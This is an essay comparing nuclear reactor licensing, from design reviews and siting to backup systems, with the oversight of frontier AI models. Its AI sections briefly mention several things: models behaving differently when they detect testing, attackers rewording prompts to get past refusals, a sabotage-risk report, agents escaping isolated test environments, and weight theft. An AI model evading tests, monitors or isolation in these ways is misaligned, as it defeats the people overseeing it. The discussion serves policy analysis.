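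The incentive has limits. The owner of every large reactor owes the same maximum, however safe the reactor is. Reactors under 100 megawatts are outside the shared fund, so many customers of the newest designers would have no such stake in each other's safety. The owners' total liability also stops at about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage above that. The Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion, including dismantling the plant.

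### What happened when plants changed owners

Supervisors also have to consider what happens when a permit passes to another company. From the late 1990s, as several states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious rule violations and workers' radiation doses. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. The sold reactors also produced more electricity.

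One explanation is that an independent company loses revenue whenever its reactor stops, which gives it a good reason to prevent the small failures that cause shutdowns. Many of the buyers also owned several reactors and could apply what they learned at one plant to the others. If that experience is why safety improved, a regulator may gain from letting experienced operators take over plants from weaker ones, even though fewer companies would then hold permits.

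The results are weaker evidence about severe accidents, since none happened during the study. A company might prevent frequent, expensive shutdowns and still skimp on equipment it expects never to use.

### Suspending or withdrawing a permit

The NRC can revoke a license if the company lied in its application, broke the rules or failed to run the plant as the license requires. It can also order a plant to shut down immediately if that is necessary for public safety. But it has nearly always preferred to keep a plant closed until the owner fixes the problem, as at Peach Bottom.

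The financial cost of a shutdown can make regulators hesitate. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected that Davis-Besse might have cracks in the parts that pass through the reactor's lid, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by December 31. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers found a hole in the lid a few weeks later. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to reduce the owner's losses.

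A regulator will find it harder to order a shutdown when many plants depend on the same supplier. In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to close because their architect-engineer, Stone & Webster, had used a faulty method to calculate whether pipes would survive an earthquake. The country could manage without five reactors for a few months, but France's experience with corroded pipes suggests that closing fifty would have been much harder.

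Congress foresaw part of this problem in the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government take over a plant and keep it running if the NRC has revoked its license but the public needs it. A takeover helps if the owner is incompetent and the reactor is sound, but not if the design is at fault.

Withdrawing a designer's permit would not make its existing plants safer, and their owners would still need the designer's drawings, test data and spare parts. A regulator with only two or three designers therefore has trouble credibly threatening to remove one.

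A regulator can restrict the designer's growth instead. After a panel covering a door opening blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the aircraft a month. Airlines could keep flying their existing planes after inspectors had checked them, but Boeing could not expand production until it satisfied the FAA about its quality control. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

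## Questions about the design

A regulator can avoid many difficult shutdowns by finding a design's faults before anyone builds it. Reviewers need to know what can go wrong, which accidents the design must withstand and whether any single failure could disable a safety function. They also ask what evidence supports each claim, how much depends on untested features and what happens beyond the design limits. Britain's review of the BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, is a good example because the regulators published their questions and the issues they left unresolved.

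### The BWRX-300 and its review

The BWRX-300 boils water in the reactor vessel and sends the steam straight to the turbine, like the company's earlier boiling-water reactors. Water moves through the core by *natural circulation*, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks, so the reactor has no pumps to push it. If the reactor loses its normal cooling, steam flows into *isolation condensers*, which are heat exchangers in pools of water. The steam condenses there and the water runs back into the vessel. The company claims that the reactor could cool itself this way for seven days without power or operator action.

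According to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants*, the first step of Generic Design Assessment takes about 12 months, the second another 12 and the third 24. Regulators raise concerns at three levels. A *query* is a request for information, an *observation* is a potential shortfall the designer must resolve, and an *issue* is a serious shortfall that could prevent acceptance.

The second and last step of the BWRX-300's assessment ran from December 2024 to December 2025. Specialists in 21 subjects worked from more than 280 documents and held more than 165 meetings with the company, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300 Step 2 Summary Report* (2025). The regulators sent 181 queries and made four observations. The public sent seven comments, none of which directly affected ONR's assessment.

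ONR reviewed the design as it stood in March 2024, while the company kept developing it for customers in Canada and the United States. ONR also relied on its earlier review of the ABWR, an older boiling-water reactor, and concentrated on what was new. Relying on an earlier review works only if the regulator learns of every important change, and the FAA did not learn of them all when it reviewed the 737 MAX.

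### What can go wrong?

A good answer lists the *initiating events*, the failures and outside shocks that could start an accident, and explains how the designer found them. The list should cover every state the plant can be in, including refueling, when the fuel still produces heat, the vessel is open, and some safety equipment may be out of service.

ONR accepted GE Vernova's method for finding faults, but most of the accident analysis covered a reactor running at power. The company's *Deterministic Safety Analysis* covers the worst reactor faults at power and one fuel-handling accident, but not faults in the pool that holds used fuel. GE Vernova says its probabilistic risk assessment was broader because it included accidents that start inside the plant in every mode of operation.

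The list may be incomplete, so a reviewer can check it against accidents at other plants and ask engineers who didn't write it to add to it.

### Which accidents must the design withstand?

*Design-basis accidents* are the ones the plant must survive without a serious release of radioactive material. For each one, the designer should provide a calculation with pessimistic assumptions and a limit chosen beforehand, such as a maximum fuel temperature.

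If a cooling pipe breaks, the BWRX-300 relies on a large reserve of water above the core and on isolation valves attached directly to the reactor vessel. Each large pipe has two valves in a single body, and either one can stop the leak. ONR welcomed this arrangement but asked about two kinds of leak that the valves would not stop. A pipe might break between the vessel and the valves, or break farther along while both valves failed for the same reason.

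ONR couldn't tell what the company was claiming about these accidents or what evidence it had, so ONR made an observation about breaks in pipes wider than 19 millimeters. The company agreed to supply the missing argument later, as part of any British project.

### Does any single failure defeat a safety function?

A reactor's safety systems have to control the chain reaction, cool the fuel and confine the radioactive material. For each function, the designer assumes that one piece of equipment after another fails and shows what would do the job instead.

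The BWRX-300 has three isolation condensers, and one is enough for any design-basis accident. Either of two mechanically different valves can start each condenser. The design therefore copes well with the failure of one part. However, several layers of its defense in depth depend on the same condensers and control rods, although the company claims the layers are independent.

ONR had a similar concern about the control systems. The reactor has systems for normal operation, a protection system that reacts when conditions go beyond normal limits, and a backup in case the protection system fails. All of them use digital technology. The backup was analog in early versions of the design, and the reactors ONR had previously assessed had backups without software. Engineers generally can't prove that a complex digital system has no hidden faults, so the protection system and its backup might have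 the same fault.

The company had used an American scoring method to assess how different its systems were from one another. ONR pointed out that the NRC itself warns against relying on this method alone. ONR made an observation asking the company to explain which design decisions would keep the systems independent.

### What evidence supports each claim?

The designer should be able to trace each claim to a test, an operating record or a calculation method that engineers have checked against experiments. Evidence from one reactor supports a claim about another only if the relevant conditions are similar.

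The company had strong evidence for its fuel, because reactors around the world already use the same type. The evidence for the condensers was less direct. Some came from the ESBWR, a larger reactor that the NRC certified but nobody has built, and ONR wanted stronger evidence that this work applies to the BWRX-300. ONR also found it complicated to trace particular engineering requirements back to the accident analysis. This matters when a designer changes a part, because someone has to know which safety claims depend on it.

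### How much rests on untested features?

The reviewer lists the design's new features and asks which safety functions each would impair if it didn't work. The designer can answer with full-scale tests, a prototype, or conventional equipment that could take over.

The condensers and isolation valves let the company leave out the safety relief valves and large steam-condensing pools used in older boiling-water reactors. The design has fewer parts that can fail, but it depends more on each one. The company planned to test the isolation valves after the British review, and ONR said a future safety case would have to justify the high reliability claimed for them.

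ONR was more confident about a new way of building the containment, in which workers lower prefabricated steel modules into a shaft and fill them with concrete. It had examined the calculations in detail, and American and Canadian regulators had already studied the method. GE Vernova Hitachi and its North American customers were also using mock-ups to find construction problems early.

### What happens beyond the design limits?

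Some accidents will be worse than the ones the designer planned for. The designer should show that a slightly worse accident doesn't turn a safe plant into a disaster, and that something would still slow the accident or contain it.

For example, the control rods might fail to enter the core, so that the chain reaction continues. The BWRX-300 can also stop the reaction by injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons. In the version ONR reviewed, an operator had to start the injection by hand, and the company didn't count on the injection in its accident analysis. The company had not analyzed any accident of this kind. ONR considered these gaps significant, but it was reassured by work on the Canadian version, which starts the injection automatically.

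The company also hadn't calculated the point at which the containment would fail after the core melted. It used cautious assumptions and expert judgment instead, which ONR accepted for the time being.

### What the review left open

According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment Step 2 Statement for the BWRX-300* (2025), the regulator found no fundamental shortfall that would rule out the design. The finding is valid for ten years but does not guarantee a permit.

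Three of ONR's observations remained open. Two were about the control systems and the pipe breaks, and the third was about decommissioning, because the company had not yet worked out how the design would make the reactor easier to take apart. The Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the GE Vernova Hitachi SMR* (2025) describes a fourth, about the company's plan not to sort some kinds of radioactive waste. The company had completed two of the nine actions required by the fourth observation, and may have to change the design if it can't justify the plan.

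For all three of its own observations, ONR accepted a credible plan instead of a finished answer, which is reasonable in a step meant to find only fatal flaws. But ONR warned that changes to the design could be slow and expensive if the company waits for a British project before doing the work. The company had not identified any improvements from the review to include in the next major version of its standard design, so the safety benefit depends largely on whether it carries out its plans.

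### From lost cooling to core damage

An *event tree* helps a reviewer see how much each claim matters. It starts with an initiating event and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor like the BWRX-300 loses its normal cooling once in ten years. The control rods fail to insert once in 100,000 attempts. If they fail, operators can inject boron, which fails one time in ten. The condensers as a group fail once in 10,000 attempts. If they fail, operators can try another way to cool the core, which also fails one time in ten. To keep the event tree small, assume that cooling works whenever the boron does.

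| What happens after cooling is lost | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rods and condensers work | 0.1 × 0.99999 × 0.9999 | About 1 in 10 | Safe |
| Rods work, condensers fail, other cooling works | 0.1 × 0.99999 × 0.0001 × 0.9 | About 1 in 110,000 | Safe |
| Rods work, condensers fail, other cooling fails | 0.1 × 0.99999 × 0.0001 × 0.1 | About 1 in 1 million | Core damage |
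| Rods fail, boron works | 0.1 × 0.00001 × 0.9 | About 1 in 1.1 million | Safe |
| Rods fail, boron fails | 0.1 × 0.00001 × 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | Core damage |

The two rows that end in core damage add up to about 1 in 900,000 per year.

ONR noticed that the company's risk assessment covered condensers that fail to start, but not condensers that start and then fail to cool the reactor because natural circulation doesn't develop. If this happened once in 1,000 attempts, the condensers would fail about 11 times in 10,000 attempts instead of once, and the chance of core damage would rise tenfold, to about 1 in 90,000 per year. If the control rods were ten times as likely to fail instead, the original chance of core damage would not quite double.

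With these figures, a reviewer who is short of time should study natural circulation before the control rods. Both results easily meet the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000, so a reviewer who only checked whether they passed would not notice the difference between them. A full assessment adds up such results for every initiating event.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation judged the company's risk assessment adequate for this step, and its *BWRX-300 GDA Step 2 Assessment Report Probabilistic Safety Analysis* reports no fundamental shortfall.

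### Prescriptive rules and safety cases

American and British regulators can ask the same questions but expect different kinds of answer. Under the NRC's *prescriptive rules*, an applicant must show that it meets set requirements. British law requires a company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The company argues in a safety case that it has done so, and ONR judges the argument against its own published principles.

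For example, a prescriptive rule might require two emergency pumps of a certain size. In a safety case, the designer would have to show that enough water reaches the core, whether or not the design uses pumps. The designer of a reactor that relies on natural circulation could make that argument, but would need an exemption from the pump rule.

Compliance with rules is easier to check, and the same rules apply to every applicant. But a company can follow every rule and still build a dangerous plant if the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee the danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the rise of safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. There is some sign of this problem in the BWRX-300's safety case, where the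 company sometimes cited American requirements without explaining how they supported its safety claims.

Safety cases are prone to a different mistake, because the company that writes one wants to conclude that its system is safe and can choose evidence that fits. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious design flaws.

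Some critics think that safety cases give false assurance because companies struggle to write good ones and reviewers struggle to check them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. A regulator can lower the risk of false assurance by treating a system as unsafe until the argument convinces it, and by paying someone to argue that the system is unsafe. It also needs more experts to review safety cases than to check compliance with rules. A sensible compromise is to use fixed rules for familiar equipment and require a full safety case for anything new.

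### What an AI developer could answer

Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case for an AI model in four parts: the scope in which it applies, the safety objectives, the arguments and the evidence. In their example, anyone with a free online account can use the model. The objective is a less than 1 in 10 million chance per year that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model isn't capable of causing such harm, and tests it for particular dangerous abilities.

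The example also includes a margin for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other tools. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer needs a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and don't claim such a case would be good enough.

The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous stops working as models improve. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make, for example, biological weapons. A developer in this position has to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

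Anthropic tried an argument partly of the second kind in an October 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging work on their own initiative. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning.

Developers can already test some of the claims in a safety case. They can check whether a model completes a certain hacking task, how long hired attackers need to get past its safeguards, and how often a monitoring system catches misbehavior that testers have planted. They can't test what people will do with the model next year using better tools. A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

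It is much harder to list what can go wrong with a general-purpose model than with a reactor, because people can ask the model for almost anything. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report written for ONR, finds that even for AI in nuclear plants, hazard analysis is very difficult and testing can achieve only so much. This is because these systems generally lack a specification of how they should behave, and people can't easily see how they reach decisions. A model that the public can use for any purpose is probably harder still to analyze.

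This is one reason there is no agreed list of accidents that an AI model must withstand. Reactor designers all plan for broken pipes and lost power, while AI developers mostly choose for themselves which dangerous abilities to test for and what level of ability is unacceptable.

A reviewer could more easily ask about single failures, by checking whether a trick that gets past the model's own refusals also gets past the system that monitors it. The reviewer could also ask what the developer would do if every safeguard failed. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

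An event tree for a model would lack reliable numbers. Engineers know roughly how often pumps fail because companies have run many similar pumps for decades. A model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and developers often replace models within months. Attackers also search for weaknesses. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, an attacker who tries 500 independent rewordings has more than a 99% chance of getting at least one answer. An analyst can therefore learn little from the 1% failure rate without also knowing how often people will try.

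### Early reactors also lacked data

An AI developer could reply that regulators permitted the first reactors without such data. American utilities were running dozens of power reactors by 1975, when the first full probabilistic risk assessment came out. Before then, regulators judged each design against a *maximum credible accident*, often a complete break in the largest cooling pipe. They required designers to show that the plant could contain the accident, and they preferred sites away from cities.

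The developer would be right that a regulator can make decisions without failure rates, but early reactor engineers had other information. They could calculate how much radioactive material a core held, and therefore the most that could escape. They had experience with pumps, valves and boilers from other power plants. In 1954 they deliberately destroyed a small reactor in Idaho to see what would happen. Nobody knows a comparable upper limit on the harm an advanced AI model could cause.

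An AI regulator could still borrow the early method. It could tell developers to assume that a skilled attacker has got past the model's refusals, and require them to show that other barriers would prevent a catastrophe. But it would have to keep revising the assumed accidents. Reactor designers and regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

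## Questions about the site

A reactor design that passes its review can still be unsuitable for a particular site. Reviewers need to know which hazards at the site could damage the plant, such as an earthquake, a flood or an explosion at a nearby factory. They also need to know how much harm the plant could do to people nearby if its barriers fail, which depends on the weather, how many people live there and how quickly they could leave.

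### From distance to containment

The first American reactors had no containment buildings, so the government kept most of them far from cities. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975, had a committee of scientists to judge their hazards. By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb, usually dated to its 1950 report, for the size of the *exclusion area*, the land around a reactor that its operator controls:

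radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, about three times its electrical output. A 3,000-megawatt reactor produces 3,000,000 kilowatts of heat. The square root of that is about 1,732, and dividing by 100 gives a radius of about 17 miles and an area of more than 900 square miles. A 10-megawatt reactor needs a radius of one mile.

The committee assumed that half of the *fission products*, the radioactive remains of split atoms, would escape in a cloud. A person at the edge of the exclusion area would then receive 300 roentgens, enough to kill some people, according to *Licensing Reform and Price-Anderson*, part of an official history of the AEC. The rule was therefore very cautious in the accident it assumed but much less so in the dose it allowed. People could live beyond the edge, but the committee wanted no large towns or important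 industries there.

Utilities wanted reactors near their customers because long transmission lines are expensive. General Electric showed a way to do this by enclosing a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel containment. The reactor was 25 to 30 miles from Albany and two neighboring cities. By 1956 the AEC's general manager expected containment to replace, or at least supplement, isolation.

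### The 1962 rule

In 1962 the AEC issued 10 CFR Part 100, which sets limits on radiation doses instead of fixed distances. The applicant assumes that much of the core melts and that the containment holds but leaks slightly, as designers expect it to. It then calculates the doses outside and uses them to draw two areas:

- In the exclusion area, the operator controls all activity and can remove anyone. A person at its edge for the first two hours may receive at most 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid.
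- The *low population zone* surrounds the exclusion area and has few enough residents that the authorities could protect them, for example by evacuating them. A person at its outer edge for the whole accident must stay within the same limits.

The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least a third farther away than the outer edge of the low population zone.

The AEC based the 25 rem limit on the dose that a radiation worker might receive once in a lifetime in an emergency. *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019) calls the thyroid limit "somewhat arbitrary." The AEC also wrote the rule to avoid conflict with sites it had already approved.

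Because the calculation assumes that the containment holds, a designer can shrink both areas by adding filters or water sprays. By the late 1970s, some people at the NRC worried that engineers could make almost any site look acceptable this way. A task force recommended fixed distances instead. Many commenters objected to the resulting proposal, and in 1996 the NRC kept the dose calculations but replaced the two limits with a single limit of 25 rem for the combined effect on the body.

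Parillo, an NRC engineer who petitioned as a private individual, points out that the new limit can allow a much larger thyroid dose than the old one. He thinks 25 rem is hard to justify for children and pregnant women, and he proposed an optional limit of 10 rem.

### Which reactors may go near cities

In late 1962 the utility Con Edison applied to build a reactor at Ravenswood, in Queens, New York City. The containment would have had concrete walls about seven feet thick and two steel shells, with pumps to return any leak to the inner one. The AEC staff's computer calculations indicated that doses would exceed the limits even if every safety system worked.

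Con Edison withdrew in January 1964, saying it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. A member of the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety noted that this statement contradicted the company's earlier complaints about the cost of transmission lines, according to *Reactors Downtown*, from a later volume of the official history.

A year later, Boston Edison proposed a reactor nine miles from the center of Boston, with a million people living within ten miles. The AEC's staff wanted to keep reactors out of large cities until engineers had more experience with the new safety systems, which might take ten years. The commissioners refused to announce a ban. The advisory committee also opposed a ban, but advised that any reactors built in cities should be "of a proven type," closely copied from ones with good operating records. The staff told Boston Edison that they would probably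 not approve the site, and the company moved to Plymouth, where it built Pilgrim.

The staff then adopted an unofficial policy of opposing any large reactor at a site with more people around it than Indian Point, which is 24 miles from New York City. They applied this policy to a plant proposed for Burlington, New Jersey, and the utility moved the plant to a sparsely populated township.

Con Edison's chairman had argued that a reactor is either safe or unsafe, no matter how many people live nearby. The staff replied that thousands of people are much easier to evacuate than millions, and that a small radioactive release in a rural area can disperse before it reaches many people. The staff had the better argument because nobody yet knew how reliable the safety systems were.

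Regulators can accept designers of more varied quality if they control where each one builds. The 1961 draft of Part 100, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria*, called for more isolated sites for novel, unproven designs. Suppose a new design is ten times as likely to have an accident as an established one, but the designer builds it where a twentieth as many people live. The expected harm to neighbors is then half as large. If the reactor runs well for some years, the designer can build the next one closer to a city.

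Isolation doesn't reduce every kind of harm. An accident in a desert could still lead a government to close safe reactors elsewhere. Isolation can also be unfair to rural residents, who bear the risk of a trial that mostly benefits people in cities.

Some designers now want to put unproven reactors on less isolated sites, and some want to leave out the massive concrete containment, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023). They argue that their reactors contain less radioactive material and use fuel that withstands higher temperatures. The first argument is strong for a very small reactor, but the second depends on tests of the fuel.

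### Emergency zones around small reactors

Large American reactors have two emergency planning zones. Within about 10 miles, the authorities prepare to evacuate or shelter people, and within about 50 miles they prepare to keep people from consuming contaminated food and water.

Since December 2023, an applicant for a small reactor has been able to calculate its own emergency planning zone instead of planning for a ten-mile radius. The zone covers the area where people could receive more than 1 rem over four days and would need protection planned in advance. If the zone lies entirely within the site, the NRC doesn't require a special evacuation plan for the neighbors.

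A smaller zone saves money and could let a reactor supply heat to a nearby factory. But it makes the emergency plan depend on the designer's accident analysis. An omission like the one ONR found in the BWRX-300's risk assessment could then both hide a weakness in the reactor and leave the neighbors without a plan.

The July 2026 proposal would make this kind of emergency planning available to all reactor types, according to the NRC. For large reactors, current NRC guidance favors sites with no more than 500 people per square mile within 20 miles. Nuclear News reports that under the proposal, the NRC would still prefer less populated areas but would allow denser ones if a comparison of the risks and benefits to society justified them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, listed December 29, 2026, as the planned date for the final rule.

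### Bodega Bay

In December 1962 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) applied to build a 325-megawatt reactor on Bodega Head, a peninsula north of San Francisco. The site had few neighbors, but it was only about 1,000 feet from the San Andreas fault zone. PG&E's consultants and scientists from two federal agencies disagreed about what the plant might have to survive:

| Hazard | PG&E's consultants | Federal scientists |
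|---|---|---|
| Shaking, compared with the force of gravity | At most 0.33 | 0.67, with peaks up to 1 |
| Movement of the ground under the plant | A few inches | 2.5 to 3 feet |
| Height of a tsunami | 15 feet | 50 feet |

PG&E did not find the federal figures for the earthquake credible but redesigned the plant to meet them. In the new design, the containment would sit on a layer of sand inside a pit, with a three-foot gap all around so that it could shift without breaking. Flexible pipes and wires would connect it to the other buildings.

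The Atomic Energy Commission staff paper *Bodega Head Nuclear Power Plant Seismic Considerations* (October 1964) judged the new design technically feasible. But strong earthquakes were almost certain during the plant's lifetime, and nobody could test the finished building. The staff asked whether a company should build there if it could find a site with fewer earthquakes.

Later that month, the advisory committee concluded that PG&E could build the plant without undue hazard to the public. The staff disagreed and called Bodega Head unsuitable "at the present state of our knowledge." PG&E withdrew three days after the AEC published both opinions. In its announcement, preserved by the NRC, the company said it still believed the plant was safe but would not build it if there was any substantial doubt.

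The siting review worked in that independent scientists challenged PG&E's assumptions before it built the reactor. But the review took almost two years, and PG&E had already excavated the site. The review also wasn't the only pressure on the company, which faced vigorous public opposition and had arranged enough generating capacity elsewhere for several years.

Even a thorough review can miss a hazard. PG&E later built two reactors farther south, at Diablo Canyon. After construction began, geologists reported a fault about three miles offshore, and the company had to strengthen the plant.

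### Fitting a standard design to a site

If a site exceeds one of the limits that the designer of a standard reactor assumed, the builder must show that the plant would still be safe there, change the plant's design, or choose another site.

In the 1960s, Commonwealth Edison planned two reactors at Zion, Illinois, with about 200,000 people living within ten miles. The AEC's staff calculated that in unfavorable weather, an accident might expose people to more radioactive iodine than the limits allowed, so they required charcoal filters as well as the sprays the company had planned.

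A builder can sometimes adapt the foundations to the site instead of redesigning the reactor. At Cruas in southeastern France, EDF had to plan for stronger earthquakes than its standard 900-megawatt design could withstand. It put the reactor buildings on rubber pads, which reduce the shaking that reaches them, and kept most of the standard design. Much of what engineers have learned at other plants therefore still applies at Cruas, but EDF also has to inspect the pads, which most of its plants don't have.

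### Several reactors on one site

Reactors on the same site face the same earthquakes and floods, rely on the same power lines, and may share equipment. The SMR Regulators' Forum's *Report on Multi-unit/Multi-module aspects specific to SMRs* (2019) warns that small reactors may share more equipment than large ones do, including the control room, the containment or the water that carries away heat. A broken turbine at one reactor could also throw fragments into the next, and construction work could endanger a reactor already running.

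Sharing has advantages too, because one reactor can supply another with electricity, water or trained staff. The regulators want the designer to show that shared equipment doesn't weaken any reactor's defenses.

Suppose a site has twelve small reactors, each with a 1 in 1 million chance per year of core damage from its own faults. There is also a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a flood that would damage all twelve cores. The chance of at least one damaged core is then about 1 in 45,000 per year, and nearly half of the accidents would involve all twelve reactors. Adding up the twelve reactors' core damage frequencies would give about 1 in 7,600 per year, because the flood would be counted once for each reactor. That total overstates how often accidents would happen and doesn't show how large they could be.

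For older plants, Part 100 treats reactors separately if an accident in one would not start an accident in another. If it could, the applicant must generally assume that all the connected reactors release radioactive material at once. The applicant must also show that the reactors' combined routine releases stay within legal limits, according to the text on FindLaw, a legal website. But reactors that pass the test for separate treatment can still fail in the same flood, as several reactors at Fukushima did.

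### What location means for AI

A frontier AI developer may train a model in one data center and then run copies in many others, some in different countries. The copies act over the internet, so a person on another continent may be in as much danger as someone who lives next to the data center. A thief who copies the model can also run it anywhere with enough suitable chips.

For an AI model, the networks it can reach matter more than the area around the computers it runs on. A reviewer could ask whether the model can reach the internet, the developer's own code or customers' systems, and what it may do there without a person's approval. The closest equivalent of a remote site is a computer network with no outside connection. A regulator could let an unproven developer test a model on such a network first, then allow more connections and users as the evidence improves.

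Such isolation is weaker than 17 miles of empty land. A useful model has to give its answers to someone, who can carry them out of the building. In 2026, AI agents also escaped from test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

A reviewer would also ask how well the developer protects the *model weights*, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer limited outgoing data to a thousandth of that speed, the theft would take about nine days, which would give guards time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits. They don't help once a developer publishes the weights.

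In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described five levels of security for model weights. They judged that developers could not yet reach the highest level, which would stop the most capable governments' best efforts at theft.

Jurisdiction is more complicated for an AI model than for a reactor, which is in one country and needs that country's permit. A French company might use an American model that runs in an Irish data center. The European Union's AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. European officials can fine such a developer or restrict its sales, but they can't inspect an American data center on their own authority.

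Current laws deal more with theft than with location. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a government. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. Neither law regulates where a developer may train a model or requires it to keep an unproven model off the internet.

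American federal policy has moved away from such questions. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report the location and computing power of very large computer clusters, and how they protected the weights of the most capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced unpublished model weights, but dropped it in May.

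The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, which gives it some influence over where other countries can train models. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed that exported chips include a way to check their location. Local governments also review data-center sites, but mainly for electricity, water, noise and land use, so a planning board can approve a building without knowing which models will run in it.

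## Questions about backup systems

A site review shows which floods, earthquakes and power cuts a plant may have to survive. Whether it survives them usually depends on its backup systems. A reviewer can ask the same questions about each one:

- How many backups are there, and how many does the job need?
- Do they differ in kind, or are they copies of one another?
- What do they share, such as power, cooling water, a building, software or a maintenance crew?
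- How often does someone test them?
- How long can they work before they need fuel, water or people from outside?

Designers can easily count their backups, but the count means little without the other answers.

### Redundancy, diversity and independence

*Redundancy* means having more equipment than the job needs, so that some of it can fail. *Diversity* means having different ways to do the same job. *Independence* means that one backup's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

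Two identical diesel generators in one basement are redundant, but a flood could stop both. Replacing one with a gas turbine adds diversity, which protects the plant against a fault in the diesel's design but not against the flood. Moving one diesel to higher ground instead protects against the flood, but copies with the same design fault can fail together even when they are far apart, as the cracks in French safety injection pipes showed. Diversity also has drawbacks, because a plant with two kinds of generator needs two sets of spare parts and its workers have to learn both machines.

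Testing matters because a standby machine can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a generator develops a hidden fault once every four years on average. If workers test it monthly, a fault lasts about two weeks before they find it, and the generator is out of order about 1% of the time. If they test it yearly, it is out of order about 12% of the time. But tests can also do harm, for example when a worker closes a valve for a test and forgets to reopen it. A plant can reduce this risk by testing its backups on different days with different crews.

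### The beta-factor model

Engineers call a complete set of backup equipment, such as a pump with its valves, power supply and controls, a *train*. The *beta-factor model* estimates how often identical trains fail together. Each train fails with probability q when the plant needs it. A fraction β of those failures comes from causes that disable every train at once, and the rest come from causes that affect only one train. The chance that two trains both fail is about:

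βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause disables both trains, and the second is the chance that each fails for its own reasons. If q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, as for the two diesels in the earlier example, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 if all failures were independent.

| Identical trains | Chance that all fail if independent | If β is 0.1 | If β is 0.01 |
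|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 5,050 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 |

When β is 0.1, a third identical train barely helps, because the shared causes that make the first two fail also make it fail. Halving β would help much more, because two trains would then both fail only about once in 1,700 attempts. A third train of a different kind could help even more. If it also fails once in 100 attempts but shares no causes of failure with the others, all three fail only about once in 92,500 attempts.

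The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every train, when a bad batch of parts might disable only two out of three. Analysts estimate β, the fraction of a train's failures that come from shared causes, from past failures, which a new design doesn't have. A designer that claims a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1 makes its two trains look more than five times as reliable without changing the plant, so a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind the number.

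### Backup feedwater in American reactors

In a pressurized-water reactor, *auxiliary feedwater* pumps supply water to the steam generators if the main supply stops. During the accident at Three Mile Island, closed valves kept this water from reaching the steam generators until an operator opened the valves about seven minutes into the accident. Workers had probably left them closed after a test two days earlier.

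The NRC then studied auxiliary feedwater at all the plants that used it. *Nuclear Powerplant Standardization* reports that the chance of failure varied widely among 33 systems, even though one regulator had approved them all. Youngblood and Papazoglou's *Auxiliary Feedwater-System Reliability Studies* reports that, among plants with Westinghouse reactors, the least reliable system was about a hundred times as likely to be unavailable as the most reliable.

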